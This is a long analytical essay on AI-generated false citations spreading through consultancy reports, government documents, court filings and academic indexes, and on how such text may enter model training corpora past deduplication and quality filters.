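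In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte for A$440,000 (about US$290,000) to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte had to compare the system's code with the law and advise whether the system worked as intended. Deloitte delivered its 237-page final report in July 2025.

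Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors. According to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025), Rudge came across a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university, on a subject outside Crawford's field. Rudge had never heard of the book and alerted journalists. On 22 August a journalist asked the department about four references.

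Emails that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released under freedom of information law include the journalist's list. Two of the references were to books that Crawford confirmed did not exist, one of which Deloitte had cited on five pages. A 2012 law journal article by Carolyn Adams also seemed not to exist. The fourth reference gave the wrong title for an article that Terry Carney had published in that issue of the *Journal of Social Security Law*. Deloitte had cited it in support of a modular design for the system, but according to the journalist, the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. If so, the article did not support Deloitte's point either. The report also contained the invented quotation from a judge, in its summary of Deanna Amato's case against the government.

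Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance. After completing the review, its team had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house chatbot, to shorten a prepared summary of the Amato case and to "complete and format" draft citations according to a style guide. Staff reviewed the results and corrected some errors but missed others.

If a draft footnote gave only an author and a rough subject, the model would have had to supply the rest, and it could have invented a plausible book based on Crawford's blog posts, which have similar titles. But Deloitte also wrote that the team had given the tools its complete source list, which should have contained the right details, so the letter doesn't fully explain how the invented books got in.

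The employment department also objected to Deloitte's account of the errors. Deloitte's staff had apologised for "poorly transcribed" citations without mentioning AI, but Deloitte then told the Department of Finance that it had informed the employment department of the cause. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary, asked Deloitte to correct that statement and to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte repaid the instalment, which was 22% of the fee. Finance officials told a Senate hearing that they had learned of the errors from the press, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte's unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

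Deloitte issued a corrected report on 26 September, after a review that it called independent but that its own chief risk officer directed. Deloitte corrected footnotes, rewrote the summary of the Amato case and edited the text for clarity. *Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a note from the new version, which states that the updates "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings and recommendations".

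Deloitte also added an AI disclosure to the methodology. According to its letter to the employment department, the disclosure covers a ChatGPT-based tool that the department had approved for analysing the system's code. Deloitte had blamed the errors on its citation formatting, which the department had not known about, but its list of changes includes no disclosure about the formatting. A reader of the corrected report could easily conclude that AI was used only for the code analysis.

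The department accepted and published the report without noticing the false references, so it relied on another body's document without checking its sources. It is much more doubtful that anyone based a decision on the false references. Deloitte had found "substantial issues" with the system and could not assure the government that it complied with the law. But the department paused the cancellation of payments because of separate legal advice, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman independently found that the system had unlawfully cancelled the payments of more than 1,000 people.

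### Deloitte's health workforce plan in Newfoundland

In May 2025 the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a 526-page plan for staffing its health service over the next ten years. Deloitte's Canadian firm had written it for nearly C$1.6 million. In November Justin Brake, a reporter for a local news outlet, found at least four references to papers that did not exist or could not be found. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* gives details of three:

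| Claim in the plan | Source that Deloitte cited | What the reporter learned |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives to keep staff cost less than recruiting and training new ones | A paper on the cost-effectiveness of a retention programme for rural nurses | Martha MacLeod, a named author, said that the team had never done such an analysis and never had the financial data for one |
| Local recruitment is usually the most cost-effective strategy | A paper on the cost-effectiveness of local recruitment | Gail Tomblin Murphy, a named author, said that it did not exist and that she had worked with only three of the six other authors |
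| The pandemic raised respiratory therapists' workload and stress | An article in a respiratory therapy journal | The link led to an article on another subject, and searches did not find the one cited |

The third claim is uncontroversial enough that a reader would probably accept it without a source. The other two matter more because they are advice to a government short of nurses and doctors on how to spend its money. The titles of both fabricated papers suggest evidence on cost-effectiveness, which would be the right kind of evidence if it existed.

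*Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) quotes Deloitte Canada's reply that it had not used AI to write the plan, only "to support a small number of research citations". The firm stood by its recommendations and promised to correct the citations. Nobody had announced a refund by late November 2025.

The province asked Deloitte to check its own work. Ricochet's *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report* describes emails showing that officials also consulted the firm on a draft reply to the reporter's questions, and that Deloitte requested a small edit. The health department says it asked Deloitte only to confirm the timeline of the review. Officials now say the plan's long-term value lies in its forecasting model for health occupations, which the false citations did not affect.

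As in Australia, the client published the document without noticing the false references. It is unclear whether the province adopted any recruitment or retention scheme because of the two claims about cost. The case did lead the province to change its procurement rules. According to Brake, bidders must now declare whether they intend to use AI, and the government may refuse or audit that use.

### Children's health, teen pregnancy and South Africa's AI policy

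Governments have also published false references. In May 2025 an American commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. issued *Make Our Children Healthy Again*, a report on chronic disease in children. The news outlet NOTUS found that seven of the report's cited studies did not exist, and some researchers said that the report misdescribed their work. The White House blamed "formatting issues". The government replaced the citations and said that the substance was unchanged.

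A year later, Kennedy's department attached new conditions to grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. Recipients had to teach "body literacy", which the department described as helping young people understand how their bodies work. The grant notices had seven footnotes on the subject. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for two counties and two organisations that sued, tried to find the sources. In a sworn statement, summarised in Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), she said that two articles appeared to be invented. She said three more had real authors but had never appeared in the journals cited, and that similar articles those authors had published elsewhere did not support the department's claims. She did not challenge the other two.

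In August 2026 the judge, Christopher Cooper, wrote that the notices cited studies that appeared either not to exist or not to support the claims, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He drew this inference from the pattern of errors and did not find that AI wrote the notices. *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) partly granted the request and barred the department from applying the policy until a final ruling. Government lawyers had argued that the suit was premature because the department had not yet awarded the grants (Education Week, 2026).

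The policy had problems beyond its false citations. Congress reserved three-quarters of the money for programmes already "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", but the department conceded in its notice that there was a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". Crosscheck argues that the false citations appeared where the law required evidence that did not exist.

If that is right, officials probably chose the policy first and looked for studies afterwards, so they did not base their decision on the false ones. The recipients would have had to act on the notices even if they had checked the footnotes, because they needed a court to excuse them from the conditions.

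South Africa's AI policy, which also had faulty citations, did less harm because the government withdrew it while it was still a draft.

### Court filings

Courts have the fullest record of unchecked AI use, because judges explain in writing why they reject an argument. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. Two New York lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that Castel punished the refusal to correct the record as well as the original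 mistake.

Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the public database of such cases. He includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, with an exception for some judges' own decisions. The database had 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By late November 2026 it had 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026).

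The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, and largely credits better models for the decline. Part of it may come from delay in finding cases. The counts for 2026, including 117 so far in the fourth quarter, total 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years. The database held only 690 cases in mid-December 2025, so Charlotin must have added about 250 pre-2026 cases since then, all but a few of them decided before that date. The third quarter's count will probably grow in the same way.

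Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." The United States alone has about 1.3 million lawyers, and Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) had used AI at work. Even if the database misses nine cases out of ten, only a small fraction of lawyers have filed invented authorities. However, the database would miss most unsupported citations, which are harder to spot than invented ones.

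#### Cases from somebody else's research

Most of these lawyers used a model themselves, but a few relied on somebody else's machine-written text. In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled on *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied, without checking, on research the client had done with AI. In the same judgment, which also covered *Ayinde v Haringey*, the court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources.

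Lawyers can now rely on machine-written text without opening a chatbot. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an invented precedent to the High Court, apparently from an AI answer that came up during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory", according to an extract quoted in guestposter's *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). In another English case, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister built an argument on an invented ruling attributed to a senior judge. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) lists it among at least 25 cases that journalists found in the year's published judgments. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a barrister's count for the whole United Kingdom, reached 100 in October, but it includes suspected cases.

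Judges can also rely on such text, which then becomes part of a court decision. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge ruled against the wife by signing an unchecked order that cited two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the order, as winning lawyers in American trial courts often do. The wife appealed, and in June 2025 Georgia's Court of Appeals set the order aside and fined the lawyer $2,500.

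Two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, told the Senate in October 2025 that members of their staff had used AI in preparing orders that the judges later withdrew because of errors.

#### The duty to verify

Some American courts have added lawyers' existing duty to verify authorities to their filing rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new state court rule that requires filings to include verification that the authorities cited "exist and are accurately cited". The librarians add that specialist legal research tools also make errors, and that a study of earlier versions found error rates of 17% to 33%. Using a specialist tool therefore doesn't satisfy the duty to verify.

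Courts hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for it, even if the lawyer paid a specialist to work on it. The court sanctions the signatory even when a junior or a client supplied the invented cases, as the client did in *Al-Haroun*, though a firm can discipline the junior itself. No such rule applies to consultancy reports.

### Medicine

The *Lancet* audit by Topaz and colleagues is the best evidence that false references reach the medical literature that guideline writers use. It found a higher rate of false references in review articles than in other papers. But a fabricated study would have difficulty getting into the core of a formal clinical guideline, because panels that use standard methods search databases, obtain each study and copy its results into a table.

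A retracted or superseded trial is more dangerous than a fabricated one, because it has data that a guideline panel can include. Fabricated references can more easily get into the background sections of guidelines, narrative reviews that one expert writes from memory, and protocols that hospital departments draft for themselves. Nobody appears to have audited those protocols.

Clinicians also ask models for answers directly. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 British general practitioners by Blease and colleagues, 20% had used tools such as ChatGPT in clinical practice. Of those who described how they used the tools, 28% had asked for possible diagnoses, which suggests that about one practitioner in 20 had done so. The American Medical Association found that 66% of physicians used some form of AI in 2024, up from 38% a year earlier, but that figure also includes software for billing and note-taking.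 Use has almost certainly grown since these surveys.

Neither survey measured whether doctors checked the answers. A doctor who uses a model to write up a consultation can check the note against their memory of what the patient said. To check a treatment recommendation, the doctor has to open the guideline, and there may not be time for that between appointments. Britain's General Medical Council requires doctors to base treatment on the best available evidence, whatever tool they use to find it.

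A chatbot can give doctors a wrong recommendation directly, without their reading any machine-written guidance. This may affect patients more than grey literature does. It also weakens the usual inference from surveys of AI use, since doctors who use chatbots heavily might read fewer guidance notes, accurate or not.

### Accountancy

The main international standard on audit evidence requires auditors to consider whether information is relevant and reliable, whoever produced it. Since December 2024, the international ethics code for accountants has included provisions on technology, which require accountants to determine whether a tool's output is appropriate for the purpose before using it.

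In June 2025 Britain's Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, warned that the big four firms were not monitoring how AI and automated tools affected the quality of their audits, as Paoli reported in the article on Deloitte's Australian report. The council was criticizing how the firms measure quality, and its warning is not evidence that auditors have relied on false references.

An auditor could still be misled by a consultancy report. Suppose a company that builds charging stations values its Chinese business on the assumption that the market will keep growing. An auditor judging whether that assumption is reasonable might look for published market figures and find the PwC report that greatly overstated the number of public charging points in China. A false reference in a firm's bulletin on accounting rules would do less damage, because the auditor can check the published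 standard.

The accountancy profession's rules do not always cover consulting work done under an accountancy firm's name. In November 2025 a Newfoundland resident, Chris Bruce, complained to the province's accountancy body about the health workforce plan. The body opened an investigation but closed it in May 2026 for lack of jurisdiction, Ricochet reported. The province had contracted with Deloitte Inc., a consulting company that is not a registered accountancy firm, and no member of the accountancy body had worked on the plan. Deloitte LLP, which the body regulates, was not involved.

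Bruce objected that the plan displayed only the name "Deloitte", which both companies use. Ryan Stack, who teaches accounting at Acadia University, told Ricochet that the consulting arm benefits from the audit arm's reputation. Readers of grey literature judge quality mainly by the issuer's name, but Deloitte's reputation rests partly on professional discipline that did not apply to this document. Government employees may face stricter consequences. A public policy scholar at Carleton University told Medicine Hat News (2025) that a federal employee who submitted such work would face at least a reprimand.

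### Who finds the errors

Outsiders found the false references in all five government documents:

| Document | Who found the errors | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Australian welfare review | An academic, who alerted journalists | Partial refund and corrected report |
| Newfoundland health workforce plan | A journalist | Promised corrections and new procurement rules |
| US children's health report | Journalists | Replaced citations |
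| South African draft AI policy | Journalists | Withdrawal |
| US teen pregnancy grant notices | A lawyer for the plaintiffs | Court order suspending the policy |

These cases show that a document can pass through a large firm and a government department without anybody looking up the sources. Officials may catch false references in other drafts and send them back, but the public is unlikely to hear about it.

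In court, the opposing lawyer is paid to look for mistakes, and a false citation discredits the side that made it. A guidance note usually has more readers than a brief, but each has little reason to look up a footnote. Suppose 500 people read a note and each has a one in 1,000 chance of looking up a particular false reference. The chance that nobody does is 0.999^500, or about 61%. If a brief has two readers, an opposing lawyer and a judge's clerk, and each has an 80% chance of looking up a particular case, the chance that neither does is 4%. These figures are invented, but under almost any realistic ones a false reference is less likely to be caught in a guidance note than in a brief.

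The expertise of readers matters as much as their number. Rudge knew Crawford's field and found the title "preposterous" without looking anything up. A hospital manager who had never heard of Crawford would have seen a reputable author and publisher. Fabricated references to named academics may therefore be the easiest to discover, since colleagues can recognise them as false and the supposed author can deny them. Nobody can do the same for an invented market survey or a vaguely titled web page.

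Courts also have an official record of the cases cited to them. Hicks describes a free tool that lets a clerk check a citation against more than 18 million others in seconds. The tool doesn't catch citations to real cases that don't support the argument or are no longer good law, and Hicks points out that commercial citators require paid subscriptions. Doctors can look up journal articles in databases, and auditors can consult the text of the standards. Officials who receive a consultancy report have no comparable way to check most of its sources.

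### Whether the findings can stand

Deloitte in Australia, Deloitte in Canada and the American government all told their critics that the citations were wrong but the findings stood. This is plausible where the findings do not depend on the citations. Deloitte's main task in Australia was to compare computer code with legislation, and a false footnote about administrative law does not change what the code does. According to Deloitte, the errors entered the report only after the team had completed the review. The employment department stood by the findings, as did the Greens, who demanded a full refund but argued that the report's substance confirmed their case against the welfare system.

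Rudge disagreed, arguing in comments reproduced in TechRadar's *Deloitte forced to refund Aussie government after admitting it used AI* that nobody can trust the recommendations of a report built on a "flawed, originally undisclosed, and non-expert methodology". This objection goes too far for the code analysis, because the department had approved the AI tool for that task. It is stronger against the legal parts. Deloitte had to rewrite its summary of the Amato case, so the errors were not confined to the footnotes. Carney's article, if the journalist described it correctly, was also a poor source for the claim about modular design, a problem that bad formatting would not explain.

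The law librarian writing in Slaw suggests that consultants may write their text first and have a model find sources for it, or let a model revise the citations. The librarian objects that both practices treat citations as less important than the text. If the consultants did write first, the firms' reply is partly true, because the conclusions never depended on the sources. But then the reader needs to know what the conclusions did depend on. Deloitte's forecasting model does not support the claim that local recruitment is the cheapest way to staff Newfoundland's hospitals, since predicting how many nurses a province will need does not show which way of hiring them costs least. The claim may be true, and may rest on the consultants' experience, but they presented it as a research finding.

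In law, an invented citation usually does undermine the conclusion, because a precedent is itself the reason for a court to rule a certain way. When the ruling a barrister cited in the Nigerian oil dispute turned out to be invented, the argument lost its authority. Judge Castel made the same point in *Mata*, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". The teen pregnancy notices resembled a legal brief more than an IT review, since the statute required proof that a programme worked.

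A finding survives the removal of a false source only if enough other support remains, and a firm would have to show this claim by claim. It could replace each false reference with a real one that supports the same statement, point to its own analysis, or withdraw the statement. Correcting only the reference list can leave the reader worse off. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who admitted using AI to revise a brief without checking its citations. The corrected version dropped the quotation marks from the invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The opposing side noticed because it had read the first version closely. A reader who saw only the second would have found no invented quotations to raise suspicion.

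## How repetition gives a false reference authority

Other writers can copy a false reference that nobody has caught. The second half of the third premise is that the reference then gains authority, because a reader who sees it in five places treats each one as further evidence that the work exists. Five citations would be good evidence if each writer had found the work independently. But if four of them copied the reference from the first, their citations add no independent evidence, and the first writer may have got the reference from a chatbot.

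Readers usually can't tell these situations apart, partly because a writer who finds a McKinsey figure in a blog post will often cite McKinsey and leave out the blog. The reference then looks the same as one from somebody who has read the McKinsey report.

### The EY loyalty report

In late 2025 EY's Canadian firm published a 44-page report on criminals who steal loyalty points, such as frequent-flyer miles. The firm's consultants used it to promote their cybersecurity services, according to International Accounting Bulletin. In May 2026 GPTZero examined the report's sources and traced one to an earlier publication.

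EY's *Points of Attack* (2025), dated 14 July 2025, ends with a table of 27 sources. One is a 2022 McKinsey "Loyalty Economics Report", with a link that goes only to McKinsey's home page. GPTZero concluded that no such report exists. It found the same title in *Points to Value* (Salazar Genovez, 2025), an article on the small British fintech site Financial IT by the head of a company that turns loyalty points into digital tokens. The article came out on 26 May, seven weeks before the date in EY's report. It lists the McKinsey report as a source and adds that it "estimates $200B in unredeemed rewards globally". EY's description is the same except that it spells out "$200 billion".

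It is unclear how the reference got into the article. Two months earlier, the same author's *From Miles To Digital Assets* (2025) said that companies issue more than $200 billion worth of points a year and that customers leave about $50 billion of that unredeemed, crediting Deloitte and another research firm. The May article described the whole $200 billion as unused and credited McKinsey.

The matching descriptions are strong evidence that EY's entry came from the article, but a chatbot with web search could have found the article and passed on its source list without anyone at EY reading it. Both writers could also have used the same third page. In any of these cases, EY's entry adds no evidence that the McKinsey report exists.

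EY used the $200 billion figure in two incompatible ways. On page 4 it is the value of all loyalty points worldwide, of which 30–50% go unused. On page 10 it is the value of the unredeemed points alone, which would make all points worth between $400 billion and $667 billion. The table has a false reference for each version. The first appears to rest on a Forbes article, "The $200 Billion Loyalty Economy", which GPTZero could not find, although a 2020 Forbes article does use that phrase. The second rests on the McKinsey report. EY's web page promoting the report, *Reinforce loyalty program safeguards*, merged the two versions. It claimed that loyalty schemes hold over $200 billion in unredeemed value and that 30–50% of these points go unused, which makes no sense because all unredeemed points are unused.

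The fraud statistics are real but old. EY writes that 72% of loyalty programmes have reported theft or fraud, and credits a payments company, Paystone, on page 6 and a fraud prevention company, Forter, on page 11. GPTZero found that the figure seems to come from a 2017 survey by the polling firm Ipsos. The two citations therefore make one survey, which was eight years old when EY used it, look like two independent sources.

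The other statistic changed as writers repeated it. Electronic Payments International's *So when was the last time you checked the balance* reports Forter's original finding, that attacks on loyalty programmes rose 89% in the first quarter of 2019 compared to 2018. Page 11 of EY's report is close, giving 89% as the rise between 2018 and 2019. Page 6 gives it as the rise "since 2019", so a reader would think that loyalty fraud had nearly doubled in the six years before the report.

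### How far EY's claims travelled

Early in 2026 the Canberra Times ran an article on scams aimed at Qantas customers that cited EY's report, and more than 60 Australian newspapers carried it, according to GPTZero. The Oberon Review's copy, *New phishing scam targets Qantas loyalty points*, credits EY with the finding that criminals treat points as a "shadow currency" and can drain accounts for weeks or months before anyone notices. It mentions neither McKinsey nor the $200 billion. The newspapers therefore spread EY's general claims, which may well be true, but not the invented reference. Still, a reader who saw the claims in several papers was reading one journalist's summary of one report.

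Aviation A2Z's later rewrite, *Qantas warns customers of phishing scams* (2026), makes the same claims about shadow currency and unnoticed theft. It credits them to "a recent industry report", cited through a newspaper, The Leader, and does not name EY. Readers who later heard that EY had withdrawn its report would have no way to connect the withdrawal to these claims.

GPTZero also asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity how long it takes on average to detect loyalty fraud. All three cited EY's report. EY's summary puts the time at 150 to 180 days and gives no source. Anyone who checked one chatbot's answer against the other two would have found all three relying on the same page. However, this was a single question, which GPTZero may have chosen because few other pages answer it. GPTZero also did not show that the figure is wrong.

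As far as is documented, the invented reference therefore spread only once, from Financial IT to EY. GPTZero describes the report as contaminating the sources that later researchers use, but concedes that its public impact is hard to measure and that it drew little attention in Canada. The spread still mattered because it moved the reference from a little-known trade site to a publication by a Big Four firm.

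### Phantom entries in Google Scholar

False academic references leave a longer record because academic search engines count citations. Google Scholar creates bare entries from other papers' bibliographies. Many of these are legitimate, such as entries for print-only books and for Tay's blog posts that scholars have cited. But Zhao and colleagues found references that lead to no real publication yet already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. The rate of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections they audited.

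The best-documented phantom is "Education governance and datafication". *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Williamson, 2026) describes how Williamson found it in December 2025, when a paper submitted to an academic journal Williamson edits cited it as Williamson's own work. The reference gave the *European Educational Research Journal*, 2021, with volume and page numbers. Williamson researches all three subjects in the title and has published in that journal, but never wrote the article. A web search found a second version of the reference, dated 2022, in a different journal and with Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. Williamson and Piattoeva have written together, but they did not write this article. Tay reports that Google Scholar's entry for the phantom had 43 citations.

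The two versions have the same title but different authors, years, journals and page numbers, which careless copying does not usually produce. More likely, language models generated the reference on separate occasions, and the title came out the same because it is such a probable one for Williamson. Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study of this phantom, which concluded that such references are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Two authors who have never seen each other's work can therefore get the same invented reference from a model, and their citations are no more independent than if one had copied the other.

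A nonexistent article is also harder to expose when many papers cite it. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the article. It said the article existed and gave as evidence a page from another journal that had cited it. The paid version sometimes recognised the fake because it found a social media post by the supposed authors, but its answer changed with the wording of the question. Tay adds that library software can generate a catalogue record from a false reference, with an option to request the work from another library.

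Sakai and colleagues describe another paper that, like the datafication article, is entirely invented. It has a Google Scholar entry, and other papers cite it. The team also found that a wrong preprint number for a real paper had spread to hundreds of citations. They point out that authors who use reference software to import references from databases like Google Scholar can pick up an invented paper without using a language model.

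### What five mentions are worth

Bayes' rule shows how much repetition should change a reader's mind. Suppose that a reader thinks there is a one in five chance that a cited report exists, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that an article is three times as likely to mention the report if it exists as if it does not. Each independent mention then multiplies the odds by three:

odds after five independent mentions = 1/4 × 3⁵ ≈ 61

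If the other four writers copied the first without looking, their mentions were equally likely whether or not the report existed, so they multiply the odds by one:

odds after one mention and four blind copies = 1/4 × 3 = 0.75

Some copiers do look. Tay cites an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury from 2003 that only about 20% of citers read the papers they cite. Suppose that each of the four copiers had a 20% chance of looking for the report, and would have dropped the reference on failing to find it. A false reference then survives each copier 80% of the time and a true one always does, so each copy multiplies the odds by 1/0.8, or 1.25:

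odds after one mention and four such copies = 1/4 × 3 × 1.25⁴ ≈ 1.8

| Five mentions | Odds that the report exists | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 61 to 1 | 98% |
| One original, four copiers who each had a 20% chance of looking | 1.8 to 1 | 65% |
| One original, four blind copies | 0.75 to 1 | 43% |

A reader who mistakes blind copies for independent mentions will be almost certain of something that is a little less likely than not.

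The name on a copy of a reference can mislead a reader as much as the number of copies. Suppose the reader thinks a big firm checks its sources, and so treats a mention by EY as ten times as likely if the report exists as if it doesn't. After the fintech article and EY's table, the odds that the report exists would be 1/4 × 3 × 10 = 7.5, or a probability of 88%. If EY took the reference from the article without checking, the probability should still be 43%, the same as after the article alone.

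The starting odds and multipliers are invented, and in practice a reader would not know which row of the table applies. Shared mistakes are the best clue to which one does. Writers who consult a real report separately will describe it in different words, so when two descriptions match as closely as those in EY's table and the Financial IT article, the second should be treated as almost no additional evidence that the report exists.

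### Whether this is new

Tay argues that phantom references are much older than chatbots, and that people created and spread them by mistyping, merging two similar papers and copying bibliographies they had not checked. Some of the papers that cite the datafication article are dated 2019 and 2021, but Tay cautions that they come from very poor sources and that the dates may be wrong. The 2019 date is also doubtful because the versions Williamson found are dated 2021 and 2022, so a genuine 2019 paper could not have cited either. But Simkin and Roychowdhury's estimate predates chatbots by almost 20 years, and the habit of citing unread work is well established.

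This objection weakens the claim that language models caused the copying, but it supports the claim that false references spread. If most writers already copied references without opening them, a tool that produces more false references will put more of them into circulation even if nobody becomes more careless. Tay notes that there was no good data on how much models had increased the supply of false references. The later audit by Zhao and colleagues provides some, since phantom entries began to rise in 2024, when fabricated references were growing fastest.

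A person who doubted a reference in 2015 would have looked for the article and probably failed to find it, but a person who asks a chatbot today may receive a confident answer based on another paper's bibliography.

### What happens to the copies after a withdrawal

GPTZero published its findings on 14 May 2026, and five days later Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026) reported that EY had removed the report. Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations* reports that the site's writers had planned to download the report and check it themselves, but it was already gone. EY told the Financial Times that it was reviewing how the report came to be published and that the report was unconnected to client work, according to Computing's *EY cybersecurity report pulled after probe finds 'AI hallucinations'*.

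EY's prominence probably helped expose the false reference. GPTZero's software scans reports by the major consulting firms, but nobody was scanning Financial IT for false references. When a large firm repeats an error, more people believe it, but somebody is also more likely to investigate.

Taking down the report could not correct the documents that had already drawn on it. EY has no control over the Financial IT article, where the McKinsey reference seems to have started. Explore Travel, a site belonging to the same Australian publisher, still had the syndicated scam article online in June 2026. Links to the deleted report lead to a missing page, which does not show whether the firm withdrew the report, moved it or never published it. Journals mark retracted papers for this reason, but other authors still cite them.

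News coverage of a withdrawal can partly substitute for a retraction notice. A person or chatbot searching for *Points of Attack* by name will now find articles about its invented sources, much as the paid version of ChatGPT sometimes found the post that exposed the datafication phantom. The coverage helps only if the search includes the report's title or EY's name. Someone who asks how long loyalty fraud goes undetected may mention neither, and Aviation A2Z's readers don't have either one to search for.

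The coverage also contains copying errors. Computing and Consulting.ca both report that GPTZero found fault with 16 of the 27 sources, or 59%. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, and National Technology News' *EY withdraws AI-generated cybersecurity report after fabricated citations found* both put the share at more than 70%. They may have confused it with GPTZero's estimate, which Consulting.ca mentions, that 72% of the report's text was machine-written. Two outlets that give the same wrong number are more likely to share a source than to have counted separately. Consulting.ca also misprints the $200 billion in the invented McKinsey report as $200 million.

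## What models learn from false documents in their training data

EY could remove its loyalty report from its website, but not from any web archive that had already copied it. AI developers build pretraining corpora largely from such archives. The argument's fourth premise is that machine-written guidance enters these corpora and filters do not remove it. The fifth is that training on this guidance makes models worse, either in general or on particular facts. The evidence for these two kinds of damage comes from different experiments.

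### From web page to corpus

Nobody has shown that any model trained on EY's report, but its likely path into training data is Common Crawl, developers' main source of web text. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) describes Common Crawl as a small non-profit with more than 9.5 petabytes of free data going back to 2008. Common Crawl scans the web about every five and a half weeks, so it probably completed four or five scans while the report was online, from late 2025 until May 2026.

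No scan covers the whole web, but professional organisations are well represented. Visokay and colleagues studied a set of well-linked sites that includes universities, government bodies, established companies and groups such as the Utah Bar Association. These sites make up about 1% of domains but 26.7% of the pages. Taking a page down keeps it out of later scans, but earlier copies stay in the archive with no note of the withdrawal. Chauhan points out that a system cannot give less weight to retracted evidence if nothing in its input mentions the retraction.

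Developers then extract the main text. On ordinary web pages this mostly means stripping out menus and advertisements. PDFs are harder because they record where each character sits on the page but often not the reading order. Many developers therefore skip PDFs, though others build collections from PDFs alone. Common Crawl also cuts off very large files, which can make a long illustrated report unreadable. EY's promotional web page, with its muddled claim about unredeemed points, therefore had a better chance of entering a corpus than the report that listed the invented McKinsey study. Blogs, bulletins and news stories that summarise long reports also have a better chance than the reports themselves.

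The next step removes duplicates. Software typically breaks each document into overlapping short sequences of words and discards documents that share most of their sequences with another. This would reduce the 60-odd newspaper copies of the Qantas scam article to one or a few, but it would not remove a false reference that several authors had copied. Two 10,000-word reports each contain 9,996 five-word sequences. If they share only one 20-word reference, they have 16 sequences in common, or less than 0.1% of their combined total, so both reports stay in the corpus, each with the false reference.

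### Why formal prose passes quality filters

According to *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026), production systems also score documents for quality, using either a perplexity filter or a classifier. A perplexity filter discards text to which a language model assigns a very low probability, such as garbled menus and strings of keywords. Machine-written prose tends to pass because the filter favours low perplexity, which detectors such as Binoculars treat as a sign of machine writing.

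A classifier learns from examples of good and bad writing. If the good examples are encyclopedia entries and textbooks, a guidance note with full sentences, orderly headings and a long bibliography will resemble them. The classifier doesn't check whether the works in the bibliography exist.

Myakala and colleagues argue that quality filters let through fluent, thoroughly synthetic collections, but they did not measure how much machine text such filters remove. Commercial developers do not publish their filters and may use stricter ones. The estimate that about a quarter of crawled pages contain machine text also applies to pages before filtering. The fourth premise is therefore well founded for guidance on public web pages, doubtful for long PDFs, and false for manuals and protocols that never leave an organisation's network.

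### What SynthSentry can detect

Myakala and colleagues designed SynthSentry to check a collection of text for machine writing before training a model on it. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases become scarce, and how much the text's predictability differs across three small language models. Machine text should have a less varied vocabulary, fewer rare phrases, and smaller differences between the models.

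The tool then compares these measurements with those of text written before chatbots. The score is the distance from the clean average, adjusted for how much each measurement normally varies and for any correlation between them. If a collection lies two standard deviations from the average on vocabulary, one on rare phrases and two on disagreement, and the three are uncorrelated, the score is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. Scores above a threshold set on other clean text count as suspicious.

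The tests were very small. Across 36 artificial collections, the score correlated strongly with the share of contamination (0.93), but a measure based on vocabulary alone correlated slightly better (0.97). The contamination was repetitive text that the researchers had written by hand, which is much easier to spot than a consultancy report. The tests on real model output used only 12 machine-written and 12 human documents for each generator. When one machine-written document was compared with one human document, the machine-written one received the more suspicious score between 81% and 97% of the time.

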